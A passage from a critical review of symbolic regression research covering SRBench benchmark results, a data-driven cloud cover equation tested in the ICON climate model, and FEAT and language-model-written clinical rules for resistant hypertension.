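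In the real-world track, the methods had to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state from data for August 2020 to April 2022. De Franca and colleagues describe a forecast two weeks ahead, based on the previous two weeks. Their earlier account, *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023), describes a forecast one day ahead from two days of lagged values but lists identical scores, so it is unclear which task the judged formulas were solving. In both accounts, five-week training blocks alternate with three-week test blocks. Most test weeks therefore had training data on both sides, which is easier than forecasting during a pandemic.

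The organisers took each method's most accurate formula from ten runs and showed it to an infectious disease expert, Dr. Majumder, with plots of its predictions. She rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust. The published totals are too high to come from the raw values, so the organisers presumably converted each component to a rank first. A single low value greatly reduces a harmonic mean. With 8 as the best rank, ranks of 8, 8 and 1 give 2.4, while three ranks of 5 give 5.

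| Place | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uDSR | 5.75 |
| 2 | QLattice | 5.21 |
| 3 | Genetic Engine | 4.99 |
| 4 | Operon | 4.80 |
| 5 | Bingo | 4.66 |
| 6 | PySR | 4.17 |
| 7 | PS-Tree | 3.15 |
| 8 | E2ET | 2.72 |

uDSR, which won the competition, combines genetic programming with neural networks and linear regression. Its formula, a plausible linear model with one interaction between inputs, predicted well. Several other entries were also accurate but returned more complicated formulas. Genetic Engine searches a typed grammar, but its entry used no knowledge of epidemics, so the competition did not test what a domain-specific language can add.

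The trust ratings are weak evidence about readability. They come from one person, who could see each method's name, accuracy and simplicity score while rating it. Accuracy and simplicity may therefore have counted twice, once directly and once through her trust rating. The organisers also acknowledge that an expert has to decide what makes a model interpretable before comparing several, and that showing every pair side by side would take far too long.

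A separate track used artificial data to test particular skills. QLattice came first, ahead of PySR and uDSR, but the top five did not differ significantly. In the recovery task, no method found the exact formula at the two hardest of the four levels. Operon came close at one of them, but its formula had coefficients of 0.19 and 0.21 where both should have been 0.2, so it did not simplify to the correct one.

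Choosing inputs was harder still. Ten of the 20 inputs were irrelevant, and no method recovered the right formula without irrelevant inputs. The highest-scoring answer, from PySR, was 7.1x₁ + x₂x₃ + 0.27x₆²x₇. This formula is easy to read, but two of its five inputs, x₂ and x₆, have no effect on the true output, so it would mislead a user who took it as an explanation.

### The 2025 edition

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, rebuilt the suite to address the objections. They cut the first part to 12 varied datasets, with at most a quarter from the Friedman family. For the second part they chose 12 small scientific datasets, seven of which contain real measurements, including Kepler's planetary data from 1619 and Hubble's galaxy data from 1929. They ran every method 30 times on each dataset instead of 10, with up to six hours for tuning and one hour for the final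 search.

The new edition covers 25 methods. According to Cava Lab's *SRBench* page, these include all 14 symbolic methods from 2021, but the page lists only ten of them. The 15 additions include PySR, Bingo, Brush, QLattice and uDSR, as well as several methods that use neural networks to propose formulas. All 25 are symbolic, so the edition adds no comparison with tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks.

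No method wins overall. Aldeia ranked all 25 by accuracy and by size, averaging over datasets and runs:

| Method | Type of search | Place for accuracy | Place for small size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQL | Shallow network with mathematical operations as its units, pruned to a formula | 1 | 20 |
| PS-Tree | Genetic programming with a separate formula for each region of the data | 2 | 24 |
| RILS-ROLS | Repeated changes to one formula, with constants fitted by least squares | 7 | 9 |
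| Genetic Engine | Genetic programming with a typed grammar | 16 | 1 or 2 |

RILS-ROLS is the only method in the top ten for both. On these average ranks, RILS-ROLS and EQL lie on the Pareto front, but PS-Tree does not, because EQL's models are both more accurate and smaller. Neither EQL nor RILS-ROLS is genetic programming, so the genetic programming systems no longer lead as clearly as they did in 2021.

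When Aldeia and colleagues instead counted only the best of the 30 runs on each dataset, three genetic programming systems, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, were among the leaders. But they picked the best run by its score on the test data, which a user choosing a formula would not have. Aldeia also helped to develop Brush. On the other hand, software problems prevented Brush and GP-GOMEA from being tuned, as most of the other systems were.

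Results differed greatly between datasets, which neither summary shows, so the team also published results for each dataset. Some methods that did badly overall were the best on a particular dataset. Tuning the constants generally helped, and most of the top methods did it. Several of the neural methods did worse than gplearn, a plain version of Koza's original approach. These neural methods could use no more than about a thousand rows when fitting constants.

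The methods were harder to rank by computational efficiency, because some of the fastest used more energy than slower ones. For methods that rely on a pretrained network, the measurements leave out pretraining, which takes far more computation than running the search.

### High accuracy with the wrong formula

On the 12 scientific datasets, the methods usually found either a longer formula that fitted better than the accepted equation or a shorter one that fitted worse. Only ITEA recovered an accepted law, Leavitt's relation between a pulsating star's brightness and the logarithm of its period. Genetic Engine did poorly on the general datasets but was on almost every Pareto front for the scientific ones because it found simpler formulas.

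Seven datasets produced a formula with a rounded R² of 1.00. One was Kepler's, where the law is that the square of a planet's period grows with the cube of its distance from the sun. The search instead found

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a-0.56)+0.78$$

where a is the distance and both quantities are standardised, meaning measured in standard deviations from their mean. The tanh curve levels off, so no planet can have a period more than 2.76 standard deviations above the mean. For the six planets Kepler knew, that works out at less than 40 years. Uranus takes 84. The dataset has only six rows, and a quarter of them were for testing, so the near-perfect score depends on about two planets.

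The Kepler formula has only ten nodes, and a reader who knows the tanh curve can see the fault if they also know that periods should keep growing with distance. This is an advantage over a black box. Other results are harder to inspect. For the wavelengths of light from hydrogen, the physical law is a simple difference between two inverse squares, but the search found a 21-node formula with one exponential nested inside another, again with a rounded R² of 1.00.

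Aldeia attributes much of this to searches that fit noise, and suggests better ways of choosing a model from the Pareto front and discouraging nested functions. However, the 2025 edition still measures size in nodes and did not repeat the expert judging. Using real measurements addresses the complaint about unrealistic sampling, but it also introduced very small datasets.

### Tables, images and text

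SRBench results indicate that, on tables of numbers, formulas can often match the accuracy of tree ensembles while being far smaller, if the user can allow a longer search. Most methods in the 2025 edition produced formulas with fewer than 50 nodes. A high score is not evidence that the formula is the true law. The best method also changes from dataset to dataset, so it makes sense to try several.

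These results provide very little evidence about performance on images or language. The widest table in the 2025 edition has 50 inputs, and E2ET, a 2022 entrant, could handle only ten. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784. More importantly, a column in a table keeps its meaning from row to row, whereas pixel 300 may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Sentences vary in length, and a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. Methods for images and text first need primitives that extract something meaningful, such as an edge or a phrase, whereas SRBench supplies the inputs ready-made.

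## A cloud cover equation in a climate model

A climate model represents the atmosphere as a large table of numbers. Each row describes one box of air, and the columns give its temperature, humidity, pressure and so on. The boxes are usually 50 to 100 km across, because a simulation of several decades would take too long to run with smaller ones. Most clouds are much smaller than a box, so cloud may cover only part of it, say 40 per cent, but the model stores just one average temperature and one average humidity for the whole box.

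The model still needs that 40% because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so the Earth's energy balance depends on how much of each box they cover. The figure is also used to calculate how droplets and ice crystals form and fall, which is called cloud microphysics. Modellers therefore use a formula to estimate cloud cover from the box's averages. Any such substitute for processes smaller than a box is called a parameterization.

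ICON, a climate model developed mainly in Germany, uses a formula that Sundqvist and colleagues published in 1989. Cloud cover C is zero until the relative humidity RH passes a threshold RH₀, which varies with height. It then rises until it reaches full cover at a saturation value RHₛ:

$$C=1-\sqrt{\frac{RH_s-RH}{RH_s-RH_0}}$$

With a threshold of 0.7 and saturation at 1, the formula gives 42% cloud cover at 90% relative humidity. It depends almost entirely on humidity. Climate models commonly produce too little low cloud over subtropical oceans, and ICON's developers compensate by artificially raising the humidity where a layer of warm air lies low over the sea.

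### From storm simulations to 600 equations

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, used symbolic regression to look for a better formula. Their data came from two 40-day global ICON simulations, starting in August 2016 and January 2020, on a grid of about 2.5 km. A grid this fine can represent individual storms, but simulating decades on it requires far too much computation. The team dropped the first ten days of each run. They counted a fine cell as completely cloudy if it held more than one milligram of condensate (cloud water and cloud ice) per kilogram of air, and as clear otherwise. Then they averaged everything to an 80 km grid, so about a thousand fine columns became one coarse column with a fractional cloud cover at each height.

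The formula could use any of 24 inputs. Seven describe the air in the box: wind speed, specific humidity, cloud water, cloud ice, temperature, pressure and relative humidity. Another 14 are the first and second derivatives of these with respect to height. The last three are altitude, surface pressure and the fraction of land below.

Twenty-four inputs are too many for current symbolic regression. GP-GOMEA and PySR are both genetic programming systems from the SRBench comparisons. GP-GOMEA used only three or four inputs and PySR five or six, however many the team supplied. So the team chose the inputs with neural networks. They trained a small network on each input alone, kept the input that predicted best, then repeatedly added whichever remaining input improved the predictions most. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change of relative humidity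 with height. Relative humidity came first even though the team had defined cloud in the fine cells by condensate alone. The procedure can miss two inputs that are useful only together, because it adds one at a time. The networks were used only to choose inputs and are not part of the final equation.

The language for PySR contained general mathematical operations and nothing specific to weather. Multiplication, addition and subtraction had the lowest complexity. Division, square roots and cubes counted as twice as complex; exponentials, logarithms and sines as three times as complex; and rarer functions, such as the gamma function, as nine times as complex. Knowledge of the field came in through the inputs and the choice among the results. The best PySR runs used only 5,000 randomly chosen rows and had a time limit of about eight hours.

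The PySR and GP-GOMEA runs together produced about 600 equations. Grundner and colleagues kept those they considered interpretable that had an R² above 0.9 and met most of seven physical conditions. The conditions require that cloud cover lies between 0 and 100%, is zero where there is no condensate, does not fall when relative humidity, cloud water or cloud ice increases, does not rise with temperature, and changes smoothly.

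The team asked for "most" of these rules to hold because the simulated atmosphere breaks some of them. When they divided the data into blocks of similar conditions, cloud cover rose with humidity in every block, but the rules for cloud water, cloud ice and temperature held in only about three quarters of the blocks on average. The first two conditions don't depend on the search, since a line of code can limit the output to between 0 and 100% and set it to zero in boxes without condensate.

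### Reading the three terms

The equation they chose came from PySR. Let r be the relative humidity minus its average of 0.6025, and t the temperature minus its average of 257.06 K, which is about −16 °C. Let g be the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height, and w and i the milligrams of cloud water and cloud ice per kilogram of air. With rounded coefficients, the covered fraction is

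$$f=\underbrace{0.444+1.159\,r-0.0145\,t+2.03\,r^2+0.00066\,t^2r}_{\text{humidity and temperature}}+\underbrace{0.2\,g^2(g+3)}_{\text{humidity gradient}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{w/1.157+i/0.307+1.06}}_{\text{lack of condensate}}$$

The first term gives air of average humidity and temperature a cover of 44%, before any deduction for missing condensate. Cover rises with humidity, more steeply in damp air because of the square, and falls with temperature. For a box at average temperature with 80% relative humidity, no change in humidity with height, and 10 mg of cloud water per kilogram of air, the equation gives 65% cover. If the same box is 10 degrees warmer, it gives 52%. Unlike the Sundqvist formula, the equation has no humidity threshold below which cover must be zero.

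The second term vanishes when humidity is the same at all heights. It peaks at 0.8 when g is −2, which means that relative humidity drops by 20 percentage points over 100 metres. To check that the term was not an accident of fitting, Grundner and colleagues looked for the places where removing it worsened predictions most. These were over the sea, about 1 km up, where warm air lay on top of cooler air. Such conditions produce marine stratocumulus, the flat sheets of low cloud off coasts such as those of Peru and California. The search had thus produced a version of the adjustment that ICON's developers make by hand. The term turns negative below g = −3. The team doubts that this has a physical cause, but such steep drops are extremely rare.

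The third term always reduces the predicted cloud cover, by 94 percentage points when there is no condensate, 10 points with 10 mg of cloud water, and 3 points with 10 mg of cloud ice. A milligram of ice therefore shrinks the reduction more than a milligram of water does. The team's simple explanation is that ice clouds usually form high up, where rising air spreads sideways and the cloud spreads with it.

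The stratocumulus explanation makes physical sense, but it concerns a term that adds little to the formula's accuracy. The team removed each term in turn and refitted the rest. The mean squared error rose by 1,300 squared percentage points without the humidity and temperature term, by 119 without the condensate term, and by only 18 without the gradient term. On a second dataset, described below, removing the gradient term did not increase the error. The explanation also relies on data simulated on a 2.5 km grid, which is known to be too coarse to represent shallow clouds properly.

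### The accuracy given up

The paper's abstract describes the equation's performance as comparable to that of neural networks. The equation has 11 free parameters in the form the team counted, an R² of 0.94 and a mean squared error of 103.95. A network with the same five inputs reached an R² of 0.962, leaving 3.8% of the variation in cloud cover unexplained, compared with about 6% for the equation. A network with all 24 inputs had a mean squared error of 30.51. The square roots of these errors, which indicate the size of a typical miss, are 10.2 percentage points of cloud cover for the equation and 5.5 for the 24-input network.

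"Comparable" is therefore accurate for small networks with three inputs (R² of 0.933) or four (0.944), but it overstates the equation's performance relative to the best networks. The four-input network outperformed the equation despite using one fewer input, so the equation's mathematical form limits its performance, and adding inputs alone would not close the gap.

The equation did worst on thin, high cirrus clouds. It underestimated their cover, and its predictions matched the real spread of values less than half as well as a network's did. Grundner and colleagues evolved a separate equation for each of four cloud types. This improved the spread of predictions for most types, but the four equations needed 33 parameters in total, and their overall error was about 113, higher than the single equation's.

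The equation was much more accurate than the other readable models. The best polynomial had an error of 191, almost twice the equation's, and the best linear model had an error of 250. Even after the team refitted the Sundqvist formula to the same data, it was less accurate than linear models with the same number of parameters. The team measured all the errors on the same validation period, but also used this period to decide when to stop training the networks and to choose among candidates, so all the errors may be slightly too low.

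### Repairing the equation and moving it to new data

Because the team had a formula, they could find its faults with school calculus. Cloud cover should never fall as humidity rises, so they differentiated the equation with respect to relative humidity and solved for the point where the slope is zero:

$$1.159+4.06\,r+0.00066\,t^2=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad RH=0.317-0.000162\,t^2$$

Below this threshold, the equation predicts more cloud cover as the air gets drier. At average temperature, the error affects air with less than about 32% relative humidity. Replacing RH with the threshold value whenever RH is lower corrects this by making the curve flat there. The replacement applies to about 1% of the samples and did not reduce accuracy.

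The 24-input network had the same kind of fault. With the other inputs at their averages, its predicted cloud cover fell once relative humidity passed 95%. Grundner and colleagues judged that a similar repair would be difficult for the network because no short expression gives the boundary of the faulty region, but they do not report trying it. Researchers can also build networks whose output never falls as a chosen input rises, and including one would have made the comparison fairer.

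The team notes that the equation can still violate the sixth condition, because cloud cover can rise with temperature in hot, humid air. By the same calculus, this begins at about 21 °C when relative humidity is 90%, conditions that are common near the surface in the tropics. The seventh condition also fails in a few cases. In 0.35% of the samples without condensate, the formula gives a positive value and the code sets it to zero, which leaves a small jump.

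A short formula also needs little data to adapt to new conditions. The team tested every scheme on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Its amounts of cloud water and ice differ a lot from those in the storm simulations. At first, every scheme performed poorly, with an R² below 0.15. The team then refitted each one on at most 27 rows of data, taken from a single column of air at a single moment, and tested it on the whole ERA5 dataset. They did this for six randomly chosen columns. The equation's median error was 148, and the best networks, with five and six inputs, had errors of 200.

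With 32 moments from across the year, these two networks overtook the equation, with errors about 35 squared percentage points lower. With 100 columns at every available moment, the schemes ranked in the same order as on the storm data, and the equation's error fell to about 62. The equation therefore has an advantage only when data are very scarce, as with a handful of measuring stations.

The refit also shows how the two datasets differ, which a network's refitted weights would not. The constants that scale cloud water and ice became about six times larger, so the same amount of condensate adds less cover in ERA5. The gradient term shrank by nearly 90%.

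### Twenty simulated years in ICON

All of these tests compared predictions with stored data. In a running climate model, cloud cover changes the radiation, which changes temperature and humidity, and these go back into the formula at the next time step, so small errors can build up. In 2025, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues put the equation into ICON's atmosphere model on an 80 km grid (*Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*).

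At first the model produced far too much cloud and cloud water. This is common when modellers replace one component, because they have tuned the others to offset the old component's errors. The team retuned 24 parameters, ten in the equation and 14 in other parts of ICON, such as convection. They defined 11 targets from observations, including the radiation balance, rainfall and global cloud cover, and penalised each simulation by how far it fell outside the observed ranges.

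The tuning used the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a set of trial settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one. It needs only the score of each run, not derivatives. To save computing time, the team started with two-day simulations and moved on to a week, a month and a year, carrying over the best settings each time. This took 830 simulations, nearly 90% of them two days long. The team then tuned the standard version of ICON the same way.

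Both versions simulated 1979 to 1999 with observed sea temperatures. The root-mean-square error of the cloud cover map was 9.87 percentage points with the equation and 11.66 with the standard formula, a reduction of 15.4%. The error fell by 75.8% over the Southern Ocean. Reductions off five subtropical coasts known for stratocumulus ranged from 24.1% near California to 54.2% near Namibia and Angola. Cloud cover over the south-eastern Pacific was one of the tuning targets, so the improvement off Chile and Peru is less surprising than the one over the Southern Ocean, though the standard version had the same target.

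ICON already had too much cloud near the poles, and the equation made this worse, adding as much as 23 percentage points of cloud cover over parts of Canada and Greenland. The pattern of heat trapped by clouds also matched observations less closely than in the tuned standard version.

Tuning kept the equation's form but changed its coefficients considerably. The constant 0.444 became 0.118, and the response to temperature nearly doubled. For the example box above, with 80% humidity and 10 mg of cloud water, the original coefficients give 65% cover and the tuned ones give 34%. The new values presumably compensate for errors elsewhere in ICON as well as describing clouds, which makes them unreliable as measurements of nature.

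### How much of the gain came from tuning?

Grundner and colleagues separated the two effects by swapping the formulas. They put the equation into the version of ICON tuned for the standard formula, and the standard formula into the version tuned for the equation. In each case they retuned only the inserted formula's parameters. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points for cloud cover and watts per square metre for radiation.

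| Rest of ICON tuned for | Formula in use | Cloud cover | Outgoing heat | Reflected sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | Standard | 11.66 | 8.62 | 11.41 |
| Standard formula | Equation | 9.71 | 8.03 | 12.22 |
| Equation | Standard | 11.59 | 8.16 | 14.64 |
| Equation | Equation | 9.87 | 8.34 | 11.30 |

The equation lowers the cloud cover error by 1.95 points in one setting and 1.72 in the other, an average of 1.84, so the gain over the automatically tuned standard model comes from the equation. Automatic tuning separately lowered the standard model's error by 0.98 points compared with tuning by hand.

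The radiation results are much weaker. The team reports an average gain of 1.27 for reflected sunlight and concludes that the equation robustly reduces the error in all three quantities. But that average depends on how badly the standard formula did in a model tuned for the new equation. In the model tuned for the standard formula, the equation increased the error in reflected sunlight. Between the two fully tuned versions, the gain was 0.11, or about 1%, for reflected sunlight and about 3% for outgoing heat. Climate models estimate cloud cover in large part to calculate radiation, and a 15% better cloud map has so far improved the radiation results only slightly.

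Since the equation is a sum, the team could also record how much each term contributed at each height during the simulation. They credit the humidity and temperature term with the improvement over the Southern Ocean and the gradient term with the improvement in the stratocumulus regions. The recorded contributions show that each term is active in the region where it is credited. Runs with one term removed would be stronger evidence that these terms caused the improvements.

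### A warmer ocean

The last test was a 20-year run with the sea surface 4 K warmer everywhere. Although the equation was fitted to today's climate, it didn't give absurd values in the warmer one. Cloud tops rose, as expected from physics and observations, and low cloud thinned out in the tropics and middle latitudes, as in many other climate models.

The comparison with the standard model, this time hand-tuned, is less reassuring. With the equation, total cloud cover fell by 1.65%, and changes in clouds added 0.53 watts per square metre of heating for each degree of warming. With the standard formula, total cloud cover rose by 1.5%, and clouds contributed 0.28 watts of cooling per degree. Clouds therefore amplify warming in the first version and dampen it in the second. Grundner and colleagues call the equation's response physically plausible, and it is, but there are no observations of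 a world 4 K warmer to check it against. They also did not repeat the swap for this run, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

### No neural network took the same test

The ICON experiment compared the equation only with the standard formula. Neither the five-input network nor the 24-input one ran inside the model, so nobody knows whether their lower errors on stored data would have made the simulated climate more accurate.

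The nearest comparison is for a different process, cloud microphysics. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) replaced ICON's microphysics scheme with a neural network of about 340,000 parameters. It used the same version of ICON and the same 80 km grid, and also tuned the model with Nelder–Mead. The network ran stably for ten years but did not reduce the model's average errors. After tuning, it missed the observational targets by more than the conventional scheme did, with a total penalty of 0.61 compared with 0.35. Most of the difference arose in July, and the training data covered 12 days in January and February.

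In their experiments, accuracy on stored data was a poor predictor of behaviour in a running model. A network trained on 200,000 samples had an R² of 0.67, and the simulation became unstable after five days. With 20 million samples, the R² rose only to 0.74, but the simulation lasted the full ten years. It still needed added rules, and without the rule that prevents negative amounts of water, runs crashed within days. Microphysics is harder than cloud cover because the network has to predict seven rates of change at once, so these results don't prove that a cloud cover network would fail.

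It does point to a practical advantage of the formula. When the new equation upset ICON's balance, the team could adjust ten constants with known meanings. Sarauer and colleagues had no such constants in their network and could adjust only the rest of ICON. They suspect that these adjustments partly hid an excess of cloud instead of correcting its cause. Grundner and colleagues also say that the equation doesn't increase the amount of computing the simulation needs.

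### Later use

The equation has since moved into a newer model, a prototype called ICON-XPP-MLe. *Machine learning-based parameterizations and analysis for the ICON model (ICON-ML)*, a German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) project report for July 2025 to June 2026, lists it as a component alongside learned schemes for radiation, convection and the height of the lowest atmospheric layer. The project was still testing these components in short simulations and had not finished tuning with ICON's land model.

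Veronika Eyring, who co-wrote both cloud cover papers, co-leads the project, and no independent group is known to have used the equation. It has not become the default even at her own institute. The microphysics study from June 2026 still tuned the humidity thresholds of the standard cloud cover formula. The same ICON project is also working on a cloud cover scheme based on quantum machine learning.

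## Clinical rules for hypertension and Parkinson's dyskinesia

Doctors need to be able to read a prediction model in a hospital's record system, because they have to decide whether to follow its advice about a patient. Most hospital systems trigger such advice with rules that experts write by hand, which is slow and has to be repeated for each condition. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to learn short rules from patient records instead, using a genetic programming system named FEAT (feature engineering automation tool).

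The team wanted to find people who should be tested for primary aldosteronism, a condition in which the body produces too much aldosterone, a hormone that helps balance sodium and potassium. The excess raises blood pressure. Doctors can treat the condition, but they miss most cases. Guidelines at the time recommended testing people who had high blood pressure with unexplained low potassium, and people with apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, which means high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs or needs at least four to control. Up to 20% of people in these groups have primary aldosteronism. The team trained FEAT to recognise patients who belonged to these groups, whether or not they had the disease.

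### Patients and diagnoses

The records came from 1,200 primary care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The team picked 1,000 at random and, because resistant hypertension is uncommon, added 200 whom hand-written rules had flagged. A physician read each patient's chart and passed unclear cases to a colleague. Patients counted as resistant if they had taken drugs from four classes for at least a month, or from three classes for more than a month and still had several high readings without an obvious explanation, such as missed doses or an acute illness. Patients who already had heart failure or chronic kidney disease counted as negative. One patient was excluded. Of the rest, 899 were used for training, including 103 with resistant hypertension, and 300 for testing, including 73 with it.

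The team converted each record into 331 numbers, including age, weight, blood pressure, summaries of 34 laboratory tests, diagnosis codes, prescriptions and the number of times the notes mentioned hypertension. Some of these inputs contained medical judgement. For example, the team counted the visits each patient made while on three blood pressure drugs, and FEAT could use that count as a single primitive. A search that started from separate lists of visits and prescriptions would have had to find that combination.

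### A language of thresholds and logic

FEAT builds a logistic regression whose inputs are small evolved expressions. If p is the probability that a patient has the condition, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\phi_1(x)+\dots+\beta_k\phi_k(x)$$

Genetic programming searches for the expressions φ, and ordinary fitting sets the weights β. The team allowed only the operators <, >, AND, OR and NOT, so an expression might be "average systolic pressure above 140 AND NOT heart failure". For each comparison, FEAT searches for a cut-off that separates patients with the condition from those without it, much as decision tree algorithms do.

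FEAT picks parents with a variant of lexicase selection, which helps preserve expressions that work for rare or difficult patients. It then uses a variant of NSGA-II to choose which candidates survive, based on both prediction error and size. After the run, FEAT deletes parts whose removal barely changes the output, such as one of two expressions that almost always give the same result.

FEAT's search produces a Pareto front of models, from which it picks the one with the lowest error on a held-out fifth of the training patients. Different random starts gave different models, so the team ran the search ten times, discarded the least accurate quarter of the models and chose the smallest of the rest. They describe this procedure as ad hoc.

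On 20 public datasets, restricting the operators and simplifying the results more than halved the size of the models with little loss of accuracy. Allowing only one evolved expression per model cut the size by a further 71%, but accuracy dropped markedly, so the team kept several expressions per model.

### The rule for resistant hypertension

The final model has six parts:

| Item in the patient's record | Weight |
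|---|---|
| More than one visit while prescribed three or more blood pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | +0.95 |
| Median of at least 1.25 visits a year while prescribed four or more drugs | +0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |
| Year-to-year variation in visits while prescribed two drugs (standard deviation) | −0.52 per unit |

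Five of the six items are yes-or-no conditions that each add a fixed amount to the score. The sixth lowers the score of patients whose number of visits while on two drugs varies a lot from year to year. Most of the rule matches doctors' definition of resistant hypertension.

Scoring a patient also requires the intercept β₀. *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (Aldeia, Herman and La Cava, 2025), a follow-up on the same patients, gives the rule as computer code with an intercept of −3.96. A patient who meets all five conditions and has no variation in visits would score 3.59 − 3.96 = −0.37, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41. The rule in the 2023 paper flags patients at 0.40 or above, so it would barely flag this one. Without the high calcium reading, the probability would be 0.32.

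A rule that strict would flag almost nobody, so it could hardly have reached the sensitivity that La Cava and colleagues report. The printed intercept and the cut-off are presumably on different scales. This doesn't affect how the rule ranks patients, but a hospital that copied the published numbers would have to set its own cut-off. One practical benefit of such a short model is that a reader can find this mismatch by hand in a minute.

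### Accuracy against size

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Lowering the cut-off for flagging patients raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.24 because 24% of the test patients have resistant hypertension.

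| Method | Area under the curve (95% interval) | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 (0.84–0.94) | 119,760 |
| FEAT | 0.78 (0.69–0.85) | 11 |
| Logistic regression with all inputs | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) | 331 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.74 (0.66–0.82) | 130 |
| Decision tree | 0.24 (0.19–0.28) | 67 |

Size is the number of nodes for FEAT and the tree methods, and the number of non-zero weights for the linear methods. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which here have nearly 120,000 nodes in total.

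La Cava and colleagues call FEAT's shortfall against the random forest small, citing cross-validation on the training patients, where FEAT scored 0.69 and the forest 0.75. The gap was twice as large on the test patients, at 0.12. For high blood pressure with low potassium, both methods scored 0.96, but FEAT used 8 nodes and the forest used 16,256.

The test set also contains 100 patients whom the hand-written rules had flagged, which probably made classification easier. To estimate performance more realistically, the team used only the 200 randomly chosen test patients and assumed that 7.5% of primary care patients have resistant hypertension. The rule had a positive predictive value of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.62. Among 1,000 primary care patients, 75 would have resistant hypertension. The rule would flag about 66 people, 46 of them correctly, and miss 29. If a fifth of the correctly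 flagged patients have primary aldosteronism, testing all 66 for it would find about nine cases.

The rule made some mistakes because it was kept short. None of its six items concerns heart failure or kidney disease, so it wrongly flagged some patients with these illnesses, who count as negative by definition. The sparse linear model lowered such patients' scores. Larger FEAT models on the Pareto front also had terms related to these illnesses, but they did worse on the patients set aside for choosing a model. The team thinks more training cases might have changed which model was chosen.

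In another test, the researchers trained the models on patients from 70% of the clinics and tested them on patients from the rest. FEAT's area under the curve for resistant hypertension was almost unchanged at 0.77, while the random forest's fell by 0.05. All of the clinics belong to one health system, so this is weak evidence of how the models would perform at hospitals elsewhere.

FEAT's final rule is a weighted checklist, much like the point scores that physicians already use. It uses none of the AND, OR and NOT operators that FEAT could have used to combine conditions. Simpler algorithms can also build such checklists and would have been the most relevant competitors, but the comparison includes none. The linear models it does include had to use raw values instead of cut-offs, and the team did not limit them to six inputs. The team expected smaller linear models to do worse but did not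 check.

They did compare models of equal size on 25 prediction tasks from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, using 35,621 patients for training and 6,281 for testing. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Largest number of terms | Average area under the ROC curve | Average area under the precision–recall curve |
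|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FEAT | 10 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FEAT | 100 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| LSTM neural network | no limit | 0.77 | 0.41 |

With ten terms, FEAT roughly matched a linear model with a hundred. The LSTM, a network designed for sequences, was the most accurate but about 10,000 times larger. It used the measurements over time, whereas FEAT and the linear models used automatically computed summaries of them. No experts designed inputs for these tasks, and the team expects that expert-designed inputs would have helped FEAT on some of them. They also doubt that a 100-term model is as readable as a 10-term one can be.

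### The calcium threshold

The finished model included calcium, which is not part of the definition of resistant hypertension and was not used in the hand-written rules. The team noticed this when they read the model and went back to the records to find out why. Patients with resistant hypertension had 4.4 times the odds of a high maximum calcium reading. High readings were also more common in patients who had spent more days on thiazide diuretics, a common type of blood pressure drug, or on beta-blockers.

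Diuretics can disturb the body's calcium balance, so a high calcium reading may reflect heavy treatment. Overactive parathyroid glands, which raise calcium, are also associated with high blood pressure. La Cava and colleagues suspect the calcium item helped the model find a few patients the hand-written rules missed, but their follow-up analysis considered only drugs. Patients who have more blood tests will also cross the threshold more often, because the highest of many readings tends to exceed the highest of a few.

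The paper calls the rule clinically intuitive but reports no experiment in which clinicians used it, predicted its output or looked for its mistakes. The evidence for readability is the rule's size and SHAP plots. In the plots, each yes-or-no item moves a patient's score by a fixed step, while the sparse linear model's score is the sum of many small effects. This difference follows from the form of the two models and does not measure what a doctor understands. The team acknowledges that limits on size and operators do not guarantee an intuitive model.

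### Language models write the rules

In the 2025 follow-up, Aldeia and colleagues had language models write the rules as short Python functions. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all since superseded. Each prompt named the condition and listed the available inputs, though some prompts listed only those the experts had chosen. A "rich" prompt also gave the experts' definition of the condition.

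The language models either wrote one program without feedback or revised it in up to ten rounds. In each round, the computer ran the program on the training patients and reported any error message. If the program worked, the language model received the program's accuracy, along with up to ten patients it had wrongly flagged and up to ten it had missed. The loop revised a single program and at the end selected the version with the best training score, whereas FunSearch keeps a population of programs.

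The first program for resistant hypertension flagged anyone with two high readings while taking three drugs, or two visits while taking four drugs. It missed 9.8% of cases. The first revision missed 84.1% because the model had gone too far in reducing false alarms, and the second revision missed 40.2%.

For the final test, the team took GPT-4o's best program from all of the runs. These are the areas under the precision–recall curve on the same 300 test patients:

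| Model | As written | After tuning its numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rich prompt and chosen inputs, no feedback | 0.71 | – | 8 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt and all inputs, no feedback | 0.61 | – | 68 |
| GPT-4o, rich prompt and chosen inputs, with feedback | 0.79 | 0.85 | 59 |
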